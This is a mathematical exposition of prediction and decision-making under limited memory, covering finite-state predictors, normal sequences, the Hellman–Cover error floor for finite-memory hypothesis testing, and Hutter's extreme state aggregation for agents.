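A finite-state predictor updates its state after each bit, and its state determines its guess for the next bit. If it makes only finitely many errors, the sequence must eventually become periodic. Once all its guesses are right, each state determines the next bit and hence the next state, so the states enter a cycle. On a sequence that never becomes periodic, the predictor errs infinitely often, but the errors may be rare. Suppose $x_t$ is 1 when $t$ is a perfect square and 0 otherwise. A predictor that always guesses 0 makes 100 errors in the first 10,000 steps, and the share of errors tends to zero.

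### Normal sequences

Other sequences offer no such easy guess. A binary sequence is normal if, for every $k$, each word of $k$ bits occurs with frequency $2^{-k}$ in the long run. Half of the bits are ones, a quarter of the adjacent pairs are 01, and so on. Fair coin tosses produce a normal sequence with probability 1, but a simple rule can produce one too. The binary counting sequence lists all words of one bit, then all words of two bits, then all words of three bits:

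$$0,\;1,\;00,\;01,\;10,\;11,\;000,\;001,\;010,\;011,\;100,\;101,\;110,\;111,\;\dots$$

Without the commas, the sequence begins 0100011011000001010011. A given $j$-bit word starts at each of the first $k-j+1$ places in exactly $2^{k-j}$ of the $k$-bit words, so its frequency in the complete list of those words approaches $2^{-j}$ as $k$ grows. Stopping partway through a list changes the frequency little, because only the first few places in the words are then unbalanced. As Merhav (2024) remarks in *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory*, a very short program can generate this sequence, so Solomonoff's predictor makes only a few errors on it.

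A predictor with a window of $k$ bits does no better than chance on any normal sequence. Let $w$ be the content of the window. The words $w0$ and $w1$ occur equally often, so whatever the predictor guesses after $w$ is wrong half the time.

Other finite-state predictors can use events from arbitrarily far back, which a window cannot. This turns out to help very little in the long run. Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, compared the best window of $k$ bits with the best machine of $m$ states on the same finite sequence. The window's share of errors exceeds the machine's by at most

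$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2(k+1)}}.$$

The machine's state $j$ steps ago and the last $j$ bits together determine its present state, so a predictor that uses both does at least as well as the machine. The proof depends on how much information the old state adds to what the $j$ bits reveal about the next bit. The sum of these amounts over $j=0,1,\dots,k$ equals the information that a state carries about the $k+1$ bits after it, which is at most $\log_2 m$ bits. So for at least one window length up to $k$, the old state adds at most $\log_2 m/(k+1)$ bits, too little to reduce the share of errors by more than the bound.

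The formula requires a window of 138 bits to come within five percentage points of every two-state machine. But the window length $k$ can grow without limit while the number of states $m$ stays fixed, and every window predictor errs half the time on a normal sequence, so every finite-state predictor must also err half the time. Guessing at random does not help, because for each state some fixed guess is at least as good. Changing state at random does not help either, since Merhav and Feder (1993), in *Universal Schemes for Sequential Decision from Individual Data Sequences*, extended the result about windows to randomized machines.

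### From finite-state to computable predictors

In *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, Leshem (2026) proved a sharp version of this contrast and placed the primitive-recursive predictors between the finite-state and the computable ones. A primitive-recursive predictor uses only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they begin, so it always halts. It may read the whole past and use a growing memory. The class is very broad, and Leshem notes that it includes trained language models with fixed weights and finite precision, provided that their computation is bounded in this way.

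Leshem studies randomized predictors that guess at random but update their state by a fixed rule, and scores them by their loss, the probability they gave to the wrong bit. On one normal sequence, every finite-state predictor, deterministic or randomized, has an average loss that tends to 1/2, while a primitive-recursive predictor makes no errors. The sequence comes from a construction by Di Paola, in which 0s and 1s are balanced even at the steps where a given machine is in a given state. If the predictor says 1 with probability $q$ in that state, its average loss there is $\frac12(1-q)+\frac12q=\frac12$.

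Leshem built a second sequence to separate the primitive-recursive predictors from the computable ones. The $k$-th block of this sequence has $k^3$ bits. A program searches for the first block on which each of the first $k$ primitive-recursive predictors errs on half of the bits, give or take $k^2$. For $k=10$, this means between 400 and 600 errors in 1,000 bits. Such a block always exists, because a block of coin tosses would fail the test with probability at most $2ke^{-2k}$, or about four in a hundred million for $k=10$. The search always ends, so the sequence is computable, and a computable predictor can get every bit right. Every primitive-recursive predictor has an average loss that tends to 1/2. The three classes therefore form a strict hierarchy:

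$$\text{finite-state}\;\subsetneq\;\text{primitive-recursive}\;\subsetneq\;\text{computable}.$$

### The guessing game

The predictor can be treated as an agent whose action at each step is a guess, 0 or 1. Its percept is the next bit of the sequence, with a reward of 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong. The guesses do not affect the bits.

If the bits come from the counting sequence, every finite-state agent averages a reward of 1/2, even if its random guesses influence its next state or it changes state at random. A history-based agent that computes each bit from the rule averages 1. An agent that starts without the rule and guesses as Solomonoff's predictor does also averages 1, because it misses at most $K(x)$ rewards in total. Discounted values averaged over a long run give the same figures, so no finite-state agent is asymptotically optimal in a class that contains this game.

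The environment is deterministic, it has a short program, and no action does lasting damage, so only memory separates the two kinds of agent. A clock would remove the difference, because the step number determines the bit and the agent would need only one state. The result also requires fixing the agent before letting the game run forever, because an agent with $N$ states can store the first $N$ answers in a table and get all of them right.

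Finite environments show the same gap. Let the sequence repeat the eight bits 00010111 forever. The next bit depends on the last three bits as follows:

| Last two bits | Next bit if a 0 came before them | Next bit if a 1 came before them |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

Each row contains one 0 and one 1, and each of the eight cases occurs once per cycle. An agent with a two-bit window therefore gets half of its guesses right, and an agent with a three-bit window gets all of them right.

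An agent with only two states can do better than a two-bit window, which has four. The two-state agent gets six out of eight guesses right if it ignores the bits and alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, so the number of states matters less here than what they store.

The example works at any size, because for every $k$ there is a repeating sequence of $2^{k+1}$ bits in which each word of $k+1$ bits occurs once per cycle. An agent that uses the last $k$ bits predicts half of the sequence correctly, and an agent that uses the last $k+1$ bits predicts all of it. By the bound of Feder and colleagues, for any fixed $m$, the score of every agent with $m$ states also falls toward 1/2 on these sequences as $k$ grows. No single finite-state agent therefore scores well on all of these sequences, even though each sequence has a finite-state agent that scores 1.

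### Matching every finite-state predictor

The failure on normal sequences still leaves room for a positive result, if the standard of comparison is finite as well. For the first $n$ bits of $x$, let $N(s,b)$ count how often bit $b$ comes right after the machine is in state $s$. With the best guess for each state, chosen in hindsight, the machine's share of errors is $\frac1n\sum_s\min\{N(s,0),N(s,1)\}$. Let $\mathrm{err}_m(x_{1:n})$ be the smallest such share among all machines with $m$ states. Feder and colleagues define the finite-state predictability of the sequence as

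$$\mathrm{err}(x)=\lim_{m\to\infty}\limsup_{n\to\infty}\mathrm{err}_m(x_{1:n}).$$

Despite the name, a low value means the sequence is easy to predict. The value is 0 for the perfect squares and for the repeated 00010111, 1/2 for every normal sequence, and almost surely 1/4 for tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/4. The order of the limits matters because if the number of states could grow as fast as $n$, a machine could memorize any sequence and the value would always be 0.

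Feder and colleagues show that finite-state machines can do no better than chance at predicting a sequence exactly when they cannot compress it. For a sequence that can be partly compressed, the compression ratio limits $\mathrm{err}(x)$ but does not determine it. If finite-state machines can compress a sequence to half its length and no further, $\mathrm{err}(x)$ can lie anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.25. It is 0.25, for instance, when every second bit is a coin toss and the others are all 0.

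The best machine differs from sequence to sequence, but one predictor can match them all. The difficulty already appears when the predictor is compared only with one-state machines, which always guess the same bit. Guessing whichever bit has been more common so far, and tossing a coin when the counts are equal, can do worse than these machines. On 010101… this method is wrong 75 percent of the time, while always guessing 0 is wrong only half the time. The counts are equal before each 0, so the coin toss is wrong half the time there. Before each 1, zeros are ahead, so the method guesses 0 and is always wrong.

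Feder and colleagues avoid this by making the guess more random as the counts approach equality. In $n$ steps, their predictor's expected number of errors exceeds that of the better constant guess by at most $\sqrt{n+1}+\frac12$, or about 100 in 10,000 steps. No deterministic predictor can guarantee this, because an opponent who knows its next guess can always choose the other bit. Every guess is then wrong, while the better constant guess is wrong at most half the time.

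To match machines with more states, the predictor keeps separate counts for each possible string of the last $k$ bits and applies the same method to each. It extends this window to $k+1$ bits only after many more than $2^k$ steps, so that the average string has appeared often enough for reliable counts. The window length then grows roughly logarithmically with the number of steps. Since predictors with long windows do nearly as well as any finite-state machine, the predictor's expected share of errors in the long run is at most $\mathrm{err}(x)$ on every sequence $x$.

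A second version uses the method behind Lempel–Ziv compression. It cuts the sequence into phrases, each the shortest that has not occurred before, and keeps separate counts for each beginning of a phrase. After $n$ bits it has about $n/\log_2 n$ states, or roughly 50,000 after a million bits. Bhatt's *Universal Prediction of m−ary Sequences* extends the basic method from bits to any finite set of symbols, which an agent with more than two possible percepts would need.

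Ziv and Merhav, in *On Context-Tree Prediction of Individual Sequences*, studied rival predictors whose window length depends on the recent bits and whose number of states grows with the length $N$ of the sequence. A single predictor can match the best of these rivals, with an excess that vanishes uniformly over all sequences, if and only if their number of states grows more slowly than $N$.

### Why universal predictors leave their class

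A predictor that matches every finite-state machine cannot itself be a finite-state machine. For any predictor with $m$ states, we can construct a sequence in which the next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. The predictor's state determines this bit and hence the next state, so the sequence soon enters a cycle of at most $m$ steps. Another finite-state predictor can predict the cycle without error, while the first has a loss of at least 1/2 at every step.

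Leshem proves the corresponding result for primitive-recursive predictors, that none of them matches all the others. Given any such predictor $Q$, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we compute the probability that $Q$ gives to a 1, to within 1/4, and make the next bit 0 if the result is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. $Q$ then gives the wrong bit a probability of at least 1/4 every time, so its loss after $N$ steps is at least $N/4$. This procedure is primitive-recursive because $Q$ is, so another predictor in the class can run it and get every bit right.

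Leshem constructs a computable predictor that matches the whole primitive-recursive class. It gradually adds predictors from a list of the entire class and averages their forecasts, with weights that shrink as their losses add up. After $N$ steps, its total loss exceeds that of any given predictor on the list by an amount of order $\sqrt N$. This order is the best possible, even when the comparison is only with the two constant guesses.

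The same kind of argument shows that no computable predictor matches all computable ones. Solomonoff's predictor succeeds on every computable sequence but is not computable, and Leshem points out that, by an argument of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, any predictor that does so must be uncomputable.

AIXI's mixture is an exception to this pattern. As Leike and Hutter note, it belongs to the class of environments that it averages, provided that a program can approximate the weights from below. The proof by contradiction fails here because no program can reliably choose the less likely of two bits. A program can approximate the mixture's probabilities only from below, and these approximations may never show which bit is less likely.

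### The regret that remains with m states

A universal predictor limited to $m$ states must, on some sequences, have a higher long-run average loss than the best rival. This excess is its regret. Meron and Feder (2004), in *Finite-memory universal prediction of individual sequences*, found that the smallest worst-case regret a machine with a fixed update rule can achieve against the better constant guess is $1/(2m)$.

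A counter with positions $1,\dots,m$ achieves this. It moves up after a 1 and down after a 0, and stays put if it is already at the end. At position $i$ it guesses 1 with probability $(2i-1)/(2m)$. Apart from a few steps at the start or finish, each move up from position $i$ pairs with a move down from position $i+1$. The expected number of errors in the pair is

$$\Big(1-\frac{2i-1}{2m}\Big)+\frac{2i+1}{2m}=1+\frac1m.$$

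A constant guess makes exactly one error in the same two steps, so the excess is $1/(2m)$ per step. When the counter stays at an end, its expected error is also $1/(2m)$. The long-run regret is therefore at most $1/(2m)$, or one percentage point with 50 states.

With other measures of error, memory buys less. Dar and Feder (2011), in *Finite-Memory Prediction as Well as the Empirical Mean*, considered sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. They scored each prediction by its squared error and compared the machine with the best constant prediction, which is the mean of the sequence. A running average has a regret that tends to zero, but it needs an ever-growing memory. For machines with a fixed number of states, the smallest worst-case regrets are:

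| States | Guessing bits | Predicting numbers, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.108 |

For large $m$, the smallest regret in the second problem shrinks only in proportion to $m^{-2/3}$, so halving it requires nearly three times as many states. Meron and Feder show that, for bits under squared error, random changes of state reduce the regret to order $1/m$. Earlier work on finite memory considered random data, including how to decide between two statistical hypotheses.

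Matching stronger rivals takes more states, because the predictor needs a separate counter for each situation that a rival can distinguish. For example, a predictor can stay within one percentage point of the best predictor that uses a two-bit window by storing the last two bits and four counters with 50 positions each. This takes $4\cdot50^4$ states, or 25 million, so 25 bits of memory are enough to store the current state.

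## Weighing evidence with finitely many states

Deciding which of two known explanations is true looks easier than matching every rival predictor on every sequence, which no fixed number of states can do. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and both are equally likely at first. If $d$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails, Bayes' rule gives odds of $1.5^d$ in favor of 0.6. When the true probability is 0.6, $d$ grows by 0.2 per toss on average, so the odds grow without limit and a Bayesian approaches certainty about the truth. The chance of favoring the wrong hypothesis is about 2 percent after 100 tosses and less than one in a billion after 1,000.

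A finite-state agent cannot store every value of $d$, and its error stops falling at some level above zero, however many tosses it sees. This level falls exponentially as the number of states grows.

### The Hellman–Cover bound

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, calculated the exact lower bound on the long-run probability of error for a machine with $m$ states. The samples are independent and all come from the same distribution, either $P_0$ or $P_1$, and the machine guesses which one after each sample. Its update rule may be randomized but may not change over time.

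The likelihood ratio of a sample $x$ is $P_0(x)/P_1(x)$. Let $L$ be the largest likelihood ratio that a sample can have, divided by the smallest. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at first, the lowest error that machines with $m$ states can approach is

$$P^*(m)=\frac{1}{1+L^{(m-1)/2}}.$$

For the coin, heads has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and tails has 2/3, so $L=2.25$ and the floor is $1/(1+1.5^{m-1})$:

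| States | Lowest long-run error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.165 |
| 10 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.00045 |

The floor is zero only if some sample can rule out a hypothesis completely, which makes $L$ infinite. For example, two states are enough to distinguish a lamp that always lights up from one that lights up half the time. The machine guesses "always" until the lamp first stays dark, then permanently switches its guess to "half the time".

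If the hypotheses have unequal prior weights $w_0$ and $w_1$, the floor is

$$P^*(m)=\frac{2\sqrt{w_0w_1L^{m-1}}-1}{L^{m-1}-1},$$

provided that $L^{m-1}$ is at least as large as the prior odds in favor of the likelier hypothesis. Otherwise the machine has too little memory to overcome the prior. If 0.6 has a prior weight of 0.9, a machine with two or three states can do no better than ignore the coin and always guess 0.6, which is wrong 10 percent of the time. A fourth state lowers the error only to 9.9 percent.

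### Why more data cannot help

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) outlines the proof, which bounds how much evidence a state can represent. Let $\mu_0(i)$ and $\mu_1(i)$ be the long-run shares of time that the machine spends in state $i$ under $P_0$ and $P_1$. We number the states so that the ratio $\lambda_i=\mu_0(i)/\mu_1(i)$ never decreases as $i$ increases, and split them into two groups between states $i$ and $i+1$.

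In the long run, the machine crosses this line upward as often as downward. Let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be the frequency of upward crossings under the two hypotheses. Every upward crossing starts in a state whose ratio is at most $\lambda_i$, and the sample that causes it has a likelihood ratio of at most $\ell_{\max}$. Every downward crossing starts in a state whose ratio is at least $\lambda_{i+1}$, with a likelihood ratio of at least $\ell_{\min}$. Therefore

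$$\lambda_{i+1}\,\ell_{\min}\,F_1\;\leq\;F_0\;\leq\;\lambda_i\,\ell_{\max}\,F_1,$$

so $\lambda_{i+1}/\lambda_i\leq\ell_{\max}/\ell_{\min}=L$. Across all $m$ states, the ratio can grow by a factor of at most $L^{m-1}$.

Now let $\alpha$ be the probability of error under $P_0$ and $\beta$ the probability of error under $P_1$. The states in which the machine guesses $P_1$ take up a share $\alpha$ of its time under $P_0$ and $1-\beta$ under $P_1$, so $\alpha/(1-\beta)\geq\lambda_1$. Likewise, $(1-\alpha)/\beta\leq\lambda_m$. Dividing the second inequality by the first gives

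$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{\alpha\beta}\leq L^{m-1}.$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives the bound. The argument applies only to machines that can get from any state to any other, but other machines do no better.

For the coin, $L=1.5^2$, so neighboring states can differ by at most the evidence of two heads. In a ten-state machine that treats both hypotheses alike, the most extreme state justifies odds of at most about 38 to 1. The Bayesian's odds reach that level when heads outnumber tails by nine, and they can keep growing.

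### A machine that approaches the bound

In the coin problem, Hellman and Cover's machine moves along a line of states like Meron and Feder's counter, up after heads and down after tails. At the top it guesses 0.6, and at the bottom it guesses 0.4. It leaves the top after tails, or the bottom after heads, with only a small probability $\delta$.

Suppose the probability of heads is 0.6. Upward and downward moves between neighboring states must balance in the long run, so each middle state is 1.5 times as common as the one below it. Working along the whole line gives

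$$\frac{\mu(m)}{\mu(1)}=\Big(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\Big)^{m-1}=1.5^{m-1}.$$

The exit probability $\delta$ cancels out of this ratio, but it determines how much time the machine spends in the middle. As $\delta$ shrinks, that time tends to zero, and the error approaches $1/(1+1.5^{m-1})$. But $\delta$ cannot be zero, because the machine would then stay forever at whichever end it reached first. So in general there is no best machine, although machines can come ever closer to the bound.

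A smaller $\delta$ also makes the machine take longer to leave the wrong end. Samaniego (1975), in *On testing simple hypotheses in finite time with Hellman-Cover automata*, studied this tradeoff for a fixed number $n$ of samples and found that the best exit probability shrinks roughly like $(\ln n)/n$.

The same design works for less symmetric problems. If the probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.8, $L$ is again 2.25, so the floor is the same as before. But the machine now tends to move up with either coin, so it must leave the top state more readily than the bottom one to compensate. With ten states, the exit probability at the top should be $6^9$ (about ten million) times that at the bottom. If samples have more than two possible values, the machine moves up only on the strongest evidence for one hypothesis, moves down only on the strongest evidence for the other, and ignores everything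 in between.

An agent that chooses its own experiments faces a similar limit. Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, considered two levers with known payoff probabilities when the agent does not know which lever is which. For levers that pay with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, their result implies that an agent with $m$ states can choose the better lever at most a fraction $2^{m-1}/(2^{m-1}+1)$ of the time. With two states this bound is 2/3, and the agent that switches levers after every zero reward achieves it. With five states the bound is 16/17.

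Choosing which coin to toss can also make the evidence stronger. If one coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8, tails on either coin doubles the odds that the other is better. Each additional state can therefore double the odds of a correct choice, compared with a factor of only 1.5 in the single-coin problem.

### What randomness saves

Without random exits, the machine leaves an end state at the first contrary toss and spends more time in the middle, where its guesses are less reliable. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) analyzes this plain counter, which guesses 0.6 in the upper half of the line and 0.4 in the lower half. For an even number of states $m$, its error probability is $1/(1+1.5^{m/2})$. With ten states, it errs 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for the randomized machine, and it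 needs 18 states to match that lower rate.

Another deterministic design closes part of the gap between the plain counter and the randomized machine. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes this design, published by Shubert and Anderson in 1973. The machine starts in the middle of a line of states and stops for good when it reaches either end. Near the middle, a contrary toss moves it back one step. Farther out, a contrary toss sends it back to a fixed point, which for this coin is a little over halfway to the end. With many states, halving the error takes about 2.2 more states in this design, compared with 1.7 for the randomized machine and 3.4 for the plain counter. The best possible rate for deterministic machines is still unknown.

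Deterministic machines are at a disadvantage because they cannot make a move arbitrarily rare. As Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020) explain in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, any move triggered by a single toss is at least as likely as the coin landing on its less likely side. To make a move depend on a rarer event, such as a long run of heads, the machine must use some of its states to count.

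Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any $m$ there are problems in which every deterministic machine with $m$ states errs almost half the time, while a randomized machine with two states almost never errs. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million, and a machine must guess which. A two-state randomized machine can switch to guessing "1 in 10,000" whenever it sees heads, and switch back after each tails with probability one in a million. Its error is about 1 percent under either hypothesis. A deterministic machine could instead restart a timer at each heads and switch back when the timer runs out, but it would need about 46,000 states to do as well.

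The loss looks smaller when measured in bits. Hellman proved that for any given problem, a deterministic machine needs at most a fixed number of extra bits to do as well as the best randomized one, however large the memory. One extra bit is enough for the coin with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, but no single number is enough for every problem. A machine also cannot always get random bits from the samples without using extra memory, because it has to store the bits it extracts.

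Apart from randomness, the design of the update rule also matters. A machine that remembers the last three tosses has eight states, and guessing by their majority gives an error of 35 percent, while the lower bound for eight states is 5.5 percent. Counting the heads in a fixed number $k$ of tosses is also wasteful. Berg and colleagues show that the machine must track both the number of heads and the number of tosses, which takes on the order of $k^2$ states, so its error falls exponentially only in the square root of the number of states.

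### What a clock adds

The floor on the error probability disappears if the update rule may depend on the step number. In 1969, Cover found a four-state rule that, with probability 1, makes only finitely many errors. Koplowitz (1975), in *Necessary and sufficient memory size for m-hypothesis testing*, showed that the minimum for two hypotheses is three states.

Cover's rule stores its current guess and one other bit. It divides the tosses into blocks that alternately test for heads and for tails. In a heads block, the bit records whether every toss in the block so far has been heads. If the whole block is heads, the guess becomes 0.6; otherwise it stays the same. Tails blocks work the same way for 0.4.

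The block lengths must grow at the right rate. Let the $i$-th heads block have $\ln i/\ln(1/0.6)$ tosses, rounded down, which is 13 tosses for the thousandth block and 27 for the millionth. If the probability of heads is 0.6, the $i$-th block succeeds with probability at least $1/i$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so infinitely many heads blocks succeed. If the probability of heads is 0.4, the chance of success falls roughly like $1/i^{1.79}$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so only finitely many heads blocks succeed. The reverse holds for tails blocks, so from some point on the guess is always right.

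A machine can use the step number to recognize ever longer runs, which are stronger evidence, even though the step number itself carries no information about the coin. A run of 27 heads multiplies the odds by about 57,000. Without a clock, a machine must count the run with its own states, so the number of states limits the length it can recognize.

A clock needs unbounded memory, since storing the step number $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. Cover noted that the rule has finite memory only if something outside the machine supplies $n$. Even when the number of tosses has a known limit $N$, using a clock does not reduce the total number of states needed. Four states for each of $N$ steps make $4N$ states, while a machine could track the exact Bayesian odds by storing $d$, which takes at most $2N+1$ values.

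Hirschler and Cover (1975), in *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter*, showed that a machine with eight states can decide whether a coin's probability of heads is rational if it also has a clock that does not count toward its memory. With probability 1, the machine makes only finitely many errors. This guarantee can fail only on a set of irrational probabilities with total length zero. Berg and colleagues consider some consequences of allowing such clocks absurd, and restrict their survey to rules that do not change over time.

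### Samples chosen by an adversary

Hellman and Cover assumed independent samples from one fixed distribution, while the general theory of agents allows each percept to depend on the whole past. Managoli and Prabhakaran relax Hellman and Cover's assumption by making each hypothesis a set of distributions. Before every sample, an adversary chooses a distribution from the true hypothesis's set. The adversary sees all earlier samples and all the machine's earlier states.

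The floor barely changes. Let $L$ now be the smallest value of the original ratio for any pair of distributions, one from each set. The lowest error that the machine can guarantee satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{L^{m-1}}}\;\leq\;P^*(m)\;\leq\;\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{C\,L^{m-2}}},$$

where $C$ is a constant between 1 and $L$ that depends on the two sets. The bounds differ by at most one state, because a machine with $m+1$ states can guarantee an error no higher than the best possible with $m$.

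The two bounds coincide in the coin problem. Suppose the adversary can choose any probability of heads from 0 to 0.4 under one hypothesis and from 0.6 to 1 under the other. The floor is still $1/(1+1.5^{m-1})$, so the adversary can do no more harm than by always using 0.4 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second.

With more than two possible samples, the machine may also need chance in the middle of the line. In one of Managoli and Prabhakaran's examples, the samples are $a$, $b$ and $c$. Under one hypothesis they are equally likely; under the other, the adversary can choose any probabilities for which $p(a)+2p(b)=1/2$. The best machine moves up after every $b$, moves up after an $a$ with probability $1/3$, and moves down after every $c$. This gives $L=4$. If the machine had to respond to each letter always or never, it could achieve at most $L=3$, because the adversary could exploit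 that rule by choosing how much probability to give $a$ and $b$.

### How much memory is enough

When hypotheses are easy to tell apart, the floor matters little in practice. Ten bits of memory give 1,024 states, and for the coin with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 the floor is about $10^{-180}$. Hellman also constructed deterministic machines whose error falls exponentially as states are added, for any fixed number of hypotheses, although the exact floor for more than two is unknown.

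When there are very many hypotheses, a shortage of memory can make learning slower rather than less accurate. Suppose an agent must learn a hidden string of $d$ bits. Each sample picks out a random set of positions and reveals whether the number of ones there is even or odd. With about $d^2$ bits of memory, the agent can store roughly $d$ samples and solve the resulting equations. Ran Raz proved that with fewer than $d^2/25$ bits, it needs at least $2^{d/25}$ samples. For a string of 1,000 bits, that is about a trillion samples instead of about a thousand. An agent with only slightly more than $d$ bits can still learn the string by waiting for samples that pick out a single position.

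The error floor is high when the hypotheses are close together. If two coins land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501, Cover and Hellman calculate that an agent with 500 states can choose the better one only about 73 percent of the time. For a single coin whose probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.5001, an agent with 1,000 states still errs at least 45 percent of the time. For any finite number of states, some pairs of coins are so similar that the agent can barely do better than guess, while a Bayesian with unlimited memory can eventually distinguish any two coins with different probabilities of heads.

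## Grouping histories by the value of actions

A finite-state agent cannot store exact odds, but it can often choose well by knowing only roughly how much each action is worth. Extreme state aggregation, proposed by Hutter in 2014, groups histories by their optimal action values, even if they lead to different futures. For every environment, finitely many such groups are enough to find a nearly optimal policy. The number needed depends only on the number of actions, the discount factor and the loss one accepts. This result gives no upper bound on the memory an agent needs to work out which group its history belongs to.

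Hutter defines value as the discounted sum of rewards, without the factor $1-\gamma$, so values range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$. The bounds that follow use this scale.

### The surrogate MDP

Let $\phi$ be a feature map with finitely many states. If the grouped process is not an MDP, two histories in the same state $s$ can give different probabilities $\nu_\phi(s',r\mid h,a)$ for the next state and reward. Hutter averages these probabilities. For each state and action, choose weights $B(h\mid s,a)$ that sum to one over the histories in $s$, and define

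$$p(s',r\mid s,a)=\sum_{h:\,\phi(h)=s}B(h\mid s,a)\,\nu_\phi(s',r\mid h,a).$$

This is the surrogate MDP. It is an MDP by construction, even though transitions between groups may depend on the whole history. The histories in the sum may have different lengths, and the weights may differ between actions. If an agent estimates $p$ by counting transitions, the weights depend on its behavior.

One of Hutter's examples shows how a surrogate can give the right values while misdescribing the process. The process has four observations and no real choice of action, and the second digit of the observation determines the group. For $\gamma=1/2$ the numbers are:

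| Observation | Group | Reward | Next group | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 1 | 5/6 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4/3 |

The two groups do not form an MDP, or anything close to one. After 00 the next group is 0 half the time, but after 10 it is never 0. Methods that merge states only if their rewards and transitions are similar would therefore keep 00 and 10 apart. Yet both have value 2/3, because the larger reward after 00 exactly offsets the lower rewards expected later.

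Now let the surrogate give 00 a weight of $w$ and 10 a weight of $1-w$. In group 0, the average reward is $w/6$ and the next group is 0 with probability $w/2$. The values 2/3 and 4/3 satisfy the surrogate's Bellman equation for group 0, since

$$\frac w6+\frac12\Big[\frac w2\cdot\frac23+\Big(1-\frac w2\Big)\frac43\Big]=\frac23,$$

and the same calculation works for group 1. Each $w$ gives a different surrogate, but all of them have the same values, which are those of the original process.

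### The loss from approximate action values

Hutter's main theorem requires only that the optimal action values within each group be close. Suppose that $|Q^*(h,a)-Q^*(h',a)|\leq\varepsilon$ for every action $a$ whenever $\phi(h)=\phi(h')$. Let $q^*$ and $v^*$ be the optimal values in the surrogate MDP, and let $\pi^*$ be its optimal policy. Then, for any choice of weights,

$$|Q^*(h,a)-q^*(\phi(h),a)|\leq\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

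and an agent that takes the action $\pi^*(\phi(h))$ after every history $h$ loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the optimal history-based policy.

The proof resembles the one for groupings that form an exact MDP. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between $Q^*(h,a)$ and $q^*(\phi(h),a)$. As before, $V^*(h)$ and $v^*(\phi(h))$ then also differ by at most $\delta$. The new step is to average the history equation over the group, using the surrogate's weights:

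$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_h B(h\mid s,a)\,Q^*(h,a)&=\sum_h B(h\mid s,a)\sum_e\nu(e\mid h,a)\big[r+\gamma V^*(hae)\big]\\
&=\sum_{s',r}p(s',r\mid s,a)\big[r+\gamma v^*(s')\big]\pm\gamma\delta\\
&=q^*(s,a)\pm\gamma\delta.
\end{aligned}$$

The surrogate's value for an action is therefore within $\gamma\delta$ of the group's average. This holds for any grouping with any weights. By assumption, the action values within a group differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so each is within $\varepsilon$ of the average. So $\delta\leq\gamma\delta+\varepsilon$, which gives $\delta\leq\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

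To bound the loss, let $s=\phi(h)$ and let $a=\pi^*(s)$ be the surrogate's best action. Then

$$V^*(h)\leq v^*(s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}=q^*(s,a)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\leq Q^*(h,a)+\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards therefore reduces the value by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that always follows the surrogate can incur this loss at every step, but a loss $k$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^k$. These weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the second factor in the bound.

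If $\varepsilon=0$, the surrogate's optimal policy is optimal in the original environment. For $\gamma=0.9$, the factor $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 200, so if action values agree to within 0.005, the loss is at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 10.

### One bound for every environment

Because action values lie in a bounded range, a grid can always provide a grouping that meets the theorem's condition. Hutter divides the range into cells of width $\varepsilon$ and lets the state record the cell of each action's value:

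$$\phi(h)=\big(\lfloor Q^*(h,a)/\varepsilon\rfloor\big)_{a\in\mathcal A}.$$

Two histories in the same state then have action values that differ by less than $\varepsilon$. To keep the loss below a chosen $\varepsilon'$, set $\varepsilon=\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^2/2$. Each action has about $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))=2/(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3)$ cells, and the state has one coordinate per action. Hutter rounds this up to a bound on the number of states,

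$$|\mathcal S|\leq\Big(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\Big)^{|\mathcal A|}.$$

With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon'=1$, the bound is $3000^2$, or 9 million states. The grid has exactly 2,001 cells per action, which makes about 4 million in total. With three actions, the bound is 27 billion.

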